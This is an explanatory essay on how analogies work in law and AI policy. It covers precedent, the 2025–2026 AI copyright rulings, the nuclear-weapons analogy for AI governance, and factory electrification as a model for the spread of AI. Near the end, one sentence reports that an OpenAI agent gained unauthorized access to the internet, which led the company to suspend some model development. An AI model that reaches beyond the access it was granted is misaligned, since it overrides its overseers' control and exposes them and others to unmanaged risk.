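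A judge who does not want to follow a precedent can sometimes distinguish it, which means finding a difference that justifies another result. Suppose a trustee, who looks after property for someone else, wrongly gives some of it away. The person who receives it has no idea that anything is wrong. A court rules that the recipient must give it back, for these reasons:

1. The property belonged to a trust.
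2. The trustee broke the trust by giving it away.
3. The recipient paid nothing for it.

In a later case the facts are the same, except that the recipient has meanwhile used the property as security for a loan. The second judge may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift in this way can keep it.

The new ruling must keep the three original conditions and add to them, and it must be compatible with the result of the first case. So the judge could not let the second recipient keep the property for having acted in good faith. The first recipient had also acted in good faith and still had to give it back, so such a ruling would imply that the first court was wrong. Even a low court may distinguish an earlier decision, but only some courts have the power to overrule one on the ground that it was wrong.

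The court in the crane case had an easier job. The Lords had already limited their principle to cases where there was no chance to examine the product, so the judges only had to notice that in this case there had been one.

### Why follow a decision that may be wrong?

Lamond argues that the fairness of treating like cases alike can't justify repeating a mistake. If a court wrongly made one person pay, that is no reason to make the next person pay. People's expectations alone can't justify following earlier decisions either, since people expect courts to follow them mainly because courts already do.

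The argument from fairness is stronger when the law allows more than one acceptable answer. When someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them, and others return them to the original owner. Both rules are defensible, but a court that chose between them afresh for every buyer would treat people unequally for no reason.

Lamond thinks the best argument is predictability. Judges make mistakes and disagree about values, so if each started from scratch, nobody could tell in advance what the law required. After 1941 a firm that repaired lifts could find out that it might have to pay an injured passenger, and train its engineers or buy insurance. Judges can still distinguish or overrule bad decisions, so the law can change, usually slowly enough for people to adjust.

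Bartha has tried to extend this defense to inquiry in general. Scientists also want some stability, which they get from theories that are simple and fit what they already believe, and some innovation, which they get from theories that open up new research or unify separate fields. A good analogy offers some of each, because it applies something familiar to something new. Bartha calls this argument preliminary, but it does give scientists a reason to consult analogies when they choose what to investigate.

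It does not give them a reason to believe what an analogy predicts. Once the courts agreed that lift repairers owe passengers a duty of care, that duty existed, but agreement among astronomers could not have made it true that there was life on Mars. The ether does not exist, even though nineteenth-century physicists were consistent about it for decades and the idea fitted their other beliefs and led to much research.

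In Lamond's terms, a decision has theoretical authority if the way the court reached it gives people good reason to think it correct, and practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is. Precedents have practical authority, which no conclusion about planets or drugs can have.

Many legal disputes also depend on predictions, such as whether a new product will ruin an old business. An earlier case can help a judge decide whether such harm matters in law, but it helps much less in predicting whether the harm will happen. The recent cases about AI and copyright involve both questions.

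### Schoolchildren and language models

In the United States, copying a copyrighted work without permission is generally illegal unless the use is fair. To decide whether it is, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor tends to favor a use that is "transformative", meaning roughly that it creates something new with a different purpose.

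In June 2025 two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to companies that had trained language models on books without the authors' permission. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), and two days later Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Chhabria did not have to follow Alsup's ruling, because one district judge's ruling does not bind another.

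In the first case, the writers who sued made the comparison themselves. They argued that training the models behind Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was like using their books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that readers may have to pay for a book once, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

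Alsup used the comparison again when he considered the effect on the market for the authors' books. The authors said that language models would produce a flood of works competing with theirs. He assumed this was true, but replied that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same result. In his view, the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that sort of competition. He held that the training was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies.

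Chhabria called the comparison "inapt". He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. For example, he said Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep selling, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not, and then fewer people would write them.

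The judges largely agreed about the facts. Both thought the training was highly transformative, and both took seriously the possibility that it would lead to a very large number of new books. They disagreed about why teaching pupils to write doesn't violate copyright law. Alsup reasoned that pupils go on to write new works and don't hand out copies of old ones. A chatbot would therefore differ critically from a pupil if it gave its users copies of the authors' books. The authors had not alleged this, and he said more than once that it would have made a different case. Chhabria thought teaching was acceptable because it doesn't destroy the incentive to write, so for him the critical difference is the speed and scale at which a language model can produce competing books.

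Chhabria seems to be right about the comparison. No court has had to consider schoolchildren who could each write a thousand novels a day, so everyone's acceptance of ordinary schools is weak evidence about how the law should treat a product that can. Also, a child who reads a book doesn't copy it, whereas Anthropic copied each book it used many times, and copyright law restricts copying. But Alsup's conclusion doesn't really depend on the comparison. If the Act doesn't protect authors from competition by new works, the number of new works makes no difference. Higher courts or Congress will have to settle whether he read the Act correctly.

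Later in his opinion, Chhabria considered a second comparison, with a professor who gives a student a book to learn from, and again pointed out differences. A language model learns by guessing missing words and correcting itself billions or trillions of times, which isn't how people read. Meta had also used the books to build a tool for anyone, which could multiply creative work far more than teaching individuals could. This time the difference in scale helped Meta, because it made the use more transformative. The two conclusions about scale are consistent, since a tool can be extremely useful and also ruin some authors' sales.

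Meta won as well. The thirteen authors had concentrated on other arguments and offered no evidence that its models would reduce sales of their books. Chhabria had rejected an analogy that made this harm legally irrelevant, but he still needed evidence that it was likely, because courts "can't decide cases based on general understandings".

No appeals court has yet chosen between the two views. Anthropic settled the first case for around $1.5 billion. The settlement covers only its past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. In the second case, the authors suing Meta asked for permission to appeal early, and Meta opposed the request in a June 2026 filing.

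### Collage tools and search engines

Artists who sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney chose a comparison that favored their side, calling the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the training images and mix them together. Critics replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas calls such disputes "battles of analogies" in *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of comparisons for AI.

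The collage tool metaphor can be wrong, because whether a program stores copies is a question of fact. That makes it an exception to Maas's view that, in a sense, a metaphor for AI can only be more or less suitable for some purpose. The answer may also vary between models. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized books almost word for word. The evidence before Chhabria was that Meta's model would not reproduce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even when experts tried to make it.

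Even if the artists are right about storage, that may not decide their case. Alsup assumed that the models contained compressed copies and still found that the training was fair use, because software around the models stopped infringing text from reaching users. A judge who agreed with him would want to know what the image generators show the public.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. ROSS advertised its product as an alternative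 to Westlaw.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware and some neighboring states, held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains how the court distinguished two kinds of earlier cases that ROSS had relied on. Courts had allowed companies to copy whole works to build search tools, but those tools did something the works did not, whereas ROSS's product did much the same job as Westlaw. Courts had also allowed companies to copy software to make compatible products, but those companies had needed to copy it to find out how it worked. ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free to copy, and had used the headnotes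 because it was easier.

The court also distinguished ROSS's product from generative AI because the product returned existing passages and never wrote anything new. Alsup had made the same distinction in 2025 to avoid following a lower court's ruling against ROSS. But the ability to write new text does not always favor the company, because although it makes the training more transformative, in Chhabria's view it also threatens the market.

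The courts' treatment of license fees is harder to reconcile. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Both California judges had refused to count the corresponding market for books. Counting lost license fees can easily become circular, since a company needs a license only if its use is not fair. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind judges in California, who may treat it as an analogy and decide how close it is to their own cases.

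### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

Maas lists 55 ways in which people describe AI, including some that hardly sound like comparisons, such as "software" or "agent". Each directs attention to different problems and therefore to different rules. A few of them show the range:

| AI as | What seems to need attention |
|---|---|
| a product | safety standards and consumer protection |
| a therapist or other adviser | confidentiality, and a duty to act in the user's interests |
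| an animal | who answers for the harm it does, and whether to protect it from abuse |
| a field of science | freedom to publish, and good research methods |
| a weapon | the laws of war, and how to stop it from spreading |

Someone who thinks of AI as a product will naturally turn to product safety law, because it already exists and regulators know how to apply it. Maas warns that this law could fail to cover dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, and harm to people's rights that doesn't look like harm to a consumer. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

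The survey shows what each comparison would imply if people accepted it, but not that comparisons determine policy. Experiments on framing have found modest effects at most, and judges also hear from the opposing side, which has good reason to attack a bad analogy. Still, Maas is right to advise, more cautiously, that anyone who offers one comparison should ask which others were available and what each leaves out.

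The choice of analogy could affect whether a company is liable for what its chatbot says. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that a chatbot's company will probably have this protection if courts treat the chatbot like a search engine, but could be liable if they treat it as a creator of content. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, so this liability could be very expensive. The Supreme Court heard two cases in 2023 that might have clarified how far the protection extends, but decided them without settling the question.

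A judge could make more progress by going back to the reason for the protection, which is that the service did not create the material. A chatbot that quotes a false accusation word for word from a web page is doing something close to what a search engine does. But the chatbot can also make up an accusation, even in the same answer, and the comparison with a search engine then fails because nobody else wrote the words.

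## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

People who advise governments about AI often argue from historical events. They have to work out for themselves why those events happened, whereas a judge who relies on an earlier case can usually read the court's reasons. The events they use most are the invention of the atomic bomb and the attempts to control it. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

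### Forty-three studies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, and left out those that didn't engage with a nuclear case or theory, or that recommended nothing. The works deal with four problems:

- how societies cope with a powerful technology in its first years
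- how rival countries can avoid disaster while competing over it
- which international institutions and agreements could control it
- how a government should regulate its safety at home

For the last of these, authors draw mostly on nuclear power stations. They suggest, for instance, that AI companies should have to show in advance that certain risks fall below a fixed limit, as nuclear operators do, and should report near misses. These suggestions don't depend on any likeness between AI and bombs, and several authors also draw them from aviation.

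Hatz's main finding is that authors often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be much alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for failures to avoid, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to widen the range of options people will consider today. Her search can't show whether the comparison led them to give better advice.

All three uses are reasonable, but they support weaker conclusions than a prediction would. A borrowed concept gives people a question to ask about AI, but doesn't answer it. The bold proposals can refute a claim that something is unthinkable, much as Leduc's chemical growths refuted a claim that something was impossible. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its official policy was to give them up eventually under international control, so nobody can say that a great power would never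 make such an offer. The precedent doesn't show that the offer could have succeeded. The physicist Niels Bohr left a 1944 meeting with President Roosevelt thinking he had won him over to international control, but the main effect was to make Roosevelt suspect that Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

### The critics, and Hatz's reply

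AI Frontiers' article gives three reasons for rejecting the comparison. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI requires no ingredient that governments can withhold from others, as they can with enriched uranium. Third, even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually as it improves. Other critics in Hatz's review add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private firms do most of the work on it, and that people disagree about its dangers, whereas Hiroshima left no doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

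These differences are real, but by Bartha's test a difference defeats an argument only if the argument depends on the feature that differs. AI's usefulness in every industry is a good reason to expect governments to resist a ban, but it has no bearing on whether spies can steal a company's secrets.

"AI" also covers many different things. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests nuclear-style rules only for AI that could do serious and widespread harm, requires large resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical equipment that someone can monitor. For AI with minimal risks, Vermeer suggests using the governance of the internet as a model. This answers much of the complaint about generality, since a treaty on the most powerful systems could leave translation software alone. But AI Frontiers makes the good point that controlling the best models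 won't achieve much if freely available models that lag slightly behind them are good enough for most criminal and military purposes.

Hatz answers the critics by arguing that differences can be instructive too. Many of the writers she reviewed explain that an IAEA for AI would struggle because software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster, and because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even on nuclear programs. Recognizing these problems has led some of them to look for something more tangible than software to control.

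She is right about that, but what they learned came from facts about software. The nuclear case supplied the question, which is the modest role that Carnap and Hempel were willing to give analogies. Anyone who actually wants to build an IAEA for AI needs more from the comparison, and so does anyone who uses it to predict what will happen. Three such predictions are common:

| | Nuclear weapons (source) | AI (target) |
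|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Key ideas reached the Soviet Union within about two years, despite strict security. | Key ideas will soon leak from a leading AI project. |
| International control | The Soviet Union rejected a plan that favored the United States. | Rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. |
| Deterrence | Neither superpower attacked the other, because each could have destroyed its attacker. | No country will try to dominate the world with AI, because its rivals could sabotage the project. |

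Whether the right-hand column follows depends on why the events in the middle column happened, which the table doesn't show.

### Szilárd and the spies

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction and kept the idea quiet because he saw its military uses. As Ord explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), only one other physicist had the idea in the next five years. In January 1939, news spread that uranium atoms can split. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently thought of a chain reaction. Szilárd persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April. A week after the team's second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project.

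MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's 72-page study of Szilárd. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI.) People had cited Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and managed to reduce the risk, and Grace wanted to know whether this was true. Hatz reports that she found limited or ambiguous success at best, although Szilárd's campaign for secrecy probably contributed to later censorship.

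Szilárd could keep the chain reaction to himself only while it was hard to think of. Once fission was public, any good physicist could take the next step. AI ideas should also be harder to keep secret when they are easier to think of. The effect is probably stronger in AI, because many groups work on the same problems and much of the groundwork is already public.

The American bomb project was far more secretive than Szilárd could have made the physicists of 1939, and Soviet spies still got into it. They learned in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American scientists had first isolated plutonium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave them a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies obtained 10,000 typed pages in total. The first edition of the project's official American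 history, which the army published in August 1945, mentioned a reactor problem that the censors had meant to keep secret. The second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and realized that the problem must be important.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and expects something similar from an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos had. Some people have proposed leaving safety work until just before AI reaches human-level general intelligence. Ord replies that rivals would by then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for it, so safety work has to happen alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

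This argument has two difficulties. First, as Ord himself notes, only the Soviets spied so well, and they were helped by the many Western intellectuals who sympathized with communism. Second, the Soviets remained years behind even after they got the ideas. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, nearly four years after Fuchs's report. Scientific work had taken only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and most of the rest went on enormous plants, which spying could not provide.

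A rival AI project would also need expensive plants, in its case data centers. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers, so someone who copies it has the finished product, as if Fuchs could have taken a working bomb and made copies of it. This difference strengthens Ord's conclusion, which requires only that the lead be short, however rivals catch up. When Anthropic developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, the company estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months.

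Secrecy also did harm inside the American government. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents hadn't seen the secret information. He convinced President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The number was so secret that the planners weren't told it. Officials and companies who keep their best AI systems secret could easily make the same kind of mistake, because it comes from how people use privileged information and has little to do with physics.

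### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American experts including Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium mines and carry out all nuclear work that could lead to weapons. They didn't think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that nobody would gain much by seizing the nearest ones if the system broke down.

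Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union replied with a plan in which the Americans would destroy their bombs within three months and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it.

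Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals won't see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI treaties, draws a different lesson in *Cold War to Code War*, that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be good for humanity.

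Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would not let foreign inspectors in. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb and expected to stay ahead for years. The two governments were already quarreling over Europe and Iran. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

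If they are right, the plan's failure is weak evidence for the lesson about fairness. A fair plan would have failed too, so failure was about equally probable whether or not unfairness mattered, and by Bayes' theorem it should barely change our view of whether it did. Boudreaux and colleagues' second case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. But Stalin had been dead for 15 years by then, and the treaty required much less of the superpowers than Baruch's plan had, because it let them keep their weapons while other countries promised not to acquire any.

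Two of the obstacles that Zaidi and Dafoe describe are more useful, because they follow from the situation itself. One is that whichever side acted first would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans could have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were and then left the agreement with their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a player who asks an opponent to show their only two cards and then decides whether to continue the game. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to disarm first and trust the Soviets afterward.

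The other obstacle is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can endanger the other. For example, an adversary could have used a list of Soviet nuclear sites to choose targets.

Both problems could arise whenever one country is ahead, so they also apply to AI, though perhaps in a milder form. A country that pauses training a new model still has its chips and can start again, whereas a country that has dismantled its bombs has to rebuild them. Satellites can already photograph the largest data centers, so an inspector would reveal less by confirming where they are, but one who can see what the computers are doing might learn military or commercial secrets. Another difference is that Truman could offer to give up the bombs because the government owned them, while most advanced AI belongs to private companies, whose shareholders would probably object to giving it up.

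*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Because this finding draws on a wider set of cases, it is a better reason for pessimism than the Baruch Plan alone. The paper considers an adapted version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a few countries would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits. Countries outside the group might well object, as many have objected to the nuclear treaty.

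### Uranium and chips

Because software is so hard to monitor, several proposals would control the specialized chips that train and run AI models, as governments control the material for bombs. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Rosenthal and Stern's explanation of why this works for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting one of these materials is the hardest step in making it, so the law focuses on them through export controls and inspections.

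| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | countries with enrichment plants, or with reactors and plants to extract plutonium | for the most advanced chips, mainly one Taiwanese company, TSMC, with Dutch machines |
| Detection | gives off radiation | give off none |
| Ordinary uses | few | very many |
| Use from a distance | impossible | customers can rent chips over the internet |
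| Amount needed | at least a few kilograms per bomb | falls as methods improve |
| Copying the product | every bomb needs more material | anyone with the file can copy a trained model |

In the first row, chips look easier to control than uranium because few industries depend so heavily on one or two companies. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see this dependence as the main reason to think controls could work. They also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

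The last two rows describe the most serious problems for permanent control. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and that better methods halve the number every year (both figures are invented). After five years it would take about 310, and inspectors would have to look for many more and much smaller sites. By contrast, nobody will ever make a bomb with a thirtieth of the usual plutonium. Controls on training chips also come too late once someone has released a dangerous model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

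Control of nuclear material has worked less well than one might expect from the comparison with AI. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets couldn't manage with poorer ore. But low-grade ore was plentiful, and captured German uranium let the Soviets start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier than they otherwise could have. The early attempt to monopolize uranium therefore at most delayed the Soviet program.

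The later record on the spread of nuclear weapons is better. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 20 countries might have them by the end of 1964, and in 2023 only nine did. But Rosenthal and Stern point out that most developed countries could make a bomb if they wanted to. Some don't because the United States has promised to defend them. Control of nuclear material therefore explains only part of why so few countries have the bomb, and no alliance gives companies or governments a comparable reason to do without AI.

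Governments can probably slow a rival down for some years by restricting its access to chips. AI Frontiers mostly accepts this, though it points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expects Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. It argues that the important question is how to use the time gained.

### Mutual assured malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. They modeled it on mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. As Hatz describes it, the United States and China would each be able to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and this could deter either from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

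Mutual assured destruction depended on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, and on the forbidden act, a nuclear attack, being impossible to overlook. It also depended on further weapons adding little to a country's security once it could be sure of retaliating. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such limit for AI, so a country could always gain by getting further ahead.

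The forbidden act is also much less clear with AI than with nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival reached superintelligence first. Sabotage would certainly prevent this, but would do the country 20 units of harm, mostly through the risk of war. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the country thinks the rival has more than a 20 percent chance of getting there first. But AI improves gradually and experts disagree about it, so one government might put the chance at 5 percent and another at 50. The rival can't know how far it may go before it provokes an attack. Less risky sabotage, such as hacking, doesn't solve the problem. If it does the country only 2 units of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2 percent, and the result would be constant sabotage.

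This proposal threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so a closer nuclear analogy is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States could have attacked the Soviet bomb program without fear of nuclear retaliation. Several generals wanted to, and even Bertrand Russell, who was known as a pacifist, called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked. The public was tired of war, and an attack would probably have led the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe. American officials also knew little about the Soviet program and thought they had years to spare. The possibility of an attack didn't deter Stalin, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most American officials.

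Countries have attacked nuclear programs since then. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025. Unlike the United States and China, neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. So this history gives some reason to expect sabotage against weak countries, but very little reason to think that the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here.

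### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

People still model proposals for governing AI on nuclear agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names two in its title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a full treaty and compares it with existing ones. The treaty would delay superintelligence until it can be developed safely. It would take effect in stages, and the paper suggests ways to find and monitor existing AI chips.

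An AI treaty will have to draw a line that countries can recognize. Paul Scharre, in a passage that BlueDot Impact reprints, argues that simple bans last longer than complicated limits. The European powers refrained from using poison gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, but Britain and Germany soon gave up trying to spare civilians from bombing. People might disagree about whether a given system violated a ban on superintelligence, even though such a ban is as simple to state as a ban on gas. The treaty would probably have to limit something measurable, such as the number of chips in one place, and keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

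In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for the United States and China to negotiate now. He compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He fears that China, expecting an American cyberattack, might strike first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and of TSMC. He proposes a détente like that of the 1970s, with an arms control agreement that covers AI. The two countries would also work together to keep models as powerful as Mythos from spreading.

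Ferguson knows that the Soviets refused to discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up. He argues that China should discuss limits before it catches up, because being behind makes it vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it stalled and built a bomb. Ferguson answers that Truman showed restraint and that today's American leaders show much less, so China has more to fear. That may be so, but a government that fears the United States because its leaders lack restraint also has less reason to trust it to keep an agreement. His comparison with the years when only the United States had the bomb supports his warning about the danger better than it supports his hope for a deal.

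A deal to stop models like Mythos from spreading would also have to come quickly. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American monopoly on the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 19 years after that. If Anthropic's estimate was right, other models would match Mythos within 18 months.

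## Comparing AI with electricity and other widely used technologies

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes it more like electricity than like nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known argument from this likeness, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet, both of which they count as "normal". But they expect its effects to take decades, and they reject the idea that a superintelligence will remake the world in a few years.

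Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products on it, individual users learn what the products are good for, and finally organizations and laws change so that the products can be fully used. A better AI model speeds up only the first stage. The later stages have their own speed limits, and the standard historical example is the electrification of factories.

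### Shafts, belts and motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American manufacturers moved away from this system.

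An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most early buyers used motors to turn their existing shafts, and in some textile mills a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the change saved less than 1 percent of the total.

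The bigger gain came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

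Manufacturers therefore knew about these gains by 1901, but the national figures took much longer to show them:

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the decade before 1919 and by 72 percent in the decade after. Over longer periods, Devine puts the growth at 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year after. Electric motors already made up about half of capacity by 1919, so installing them can't have been enough to produce the faster growth. The table doesn't show how much of the later growth came from redesigned factories, since manufacturers were also adopting assembly lines and other new methods in those years.

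The delay had several causes. Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. In the 1890s most engineers advised against them for all but the largest machines. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which the economic historian Paul David gave more weight to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

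*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the two technologies to explain why productivity was growing slowly despite great advances in electronics. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity did surge in the late 1990s, as DeLong notes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*.

David's comparison gave reason in 1990 to expect something like that surge, so it has passed one test. But the faster growth didn't last. Output per hour in American business grew by only 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Some skeptics also argued that the spread of computers had little in common with that of electricity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* disputes this with further evidence.

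### Motors could not redesign the factory

The delay with electricity is a reason to expect a similar delay with AI only if the same causes apply. One cause was that people had to work out how to use motors well, and the motors couldn't help with that. An AI system can draw up a plan for reorganizing an office, write the software the plan requires and do some of the work itself. It can also do research, including research on better AI. If a shortage of people who knew how to redesign a factory held electricity back, AI's ability to do this kind of work is a critical difference in Bartha's sense.

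The cause that David stressed also looks weaker for AI. A firm usually doesn't have to abandon a building to use AI, because the expensive equipment is in someone else's data center.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside it, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. This is a good reason to expect airports, hospitals and courts to adopt AI slowly. But regulation and coordination problems were not the main causes of delay in the factories, whose owners could rearrange their own machines without asking anyone. The history of electrification therefore supports the forecast less than it seems to, and much of the evidence for it has to come from present-day institutions.

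One kind of delay in adopting AI can disappear quickly. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, and fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. In 2025 the company released GPT-5 with software that picks the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The guide cites the 1 percent as evidence that people adopt AI slowly. No maker of motors could have changed how all its customers used them with one update, so the later rise counts against the guide's claim, although the update didn't reorganize anyone's workplace.

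AI can also cause trouble before anyone adopts it. In September 2026, OpenAI suspended development of some models after one of its agents gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*. The guide, however, says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and the comparison with electricity supports only the economic one.

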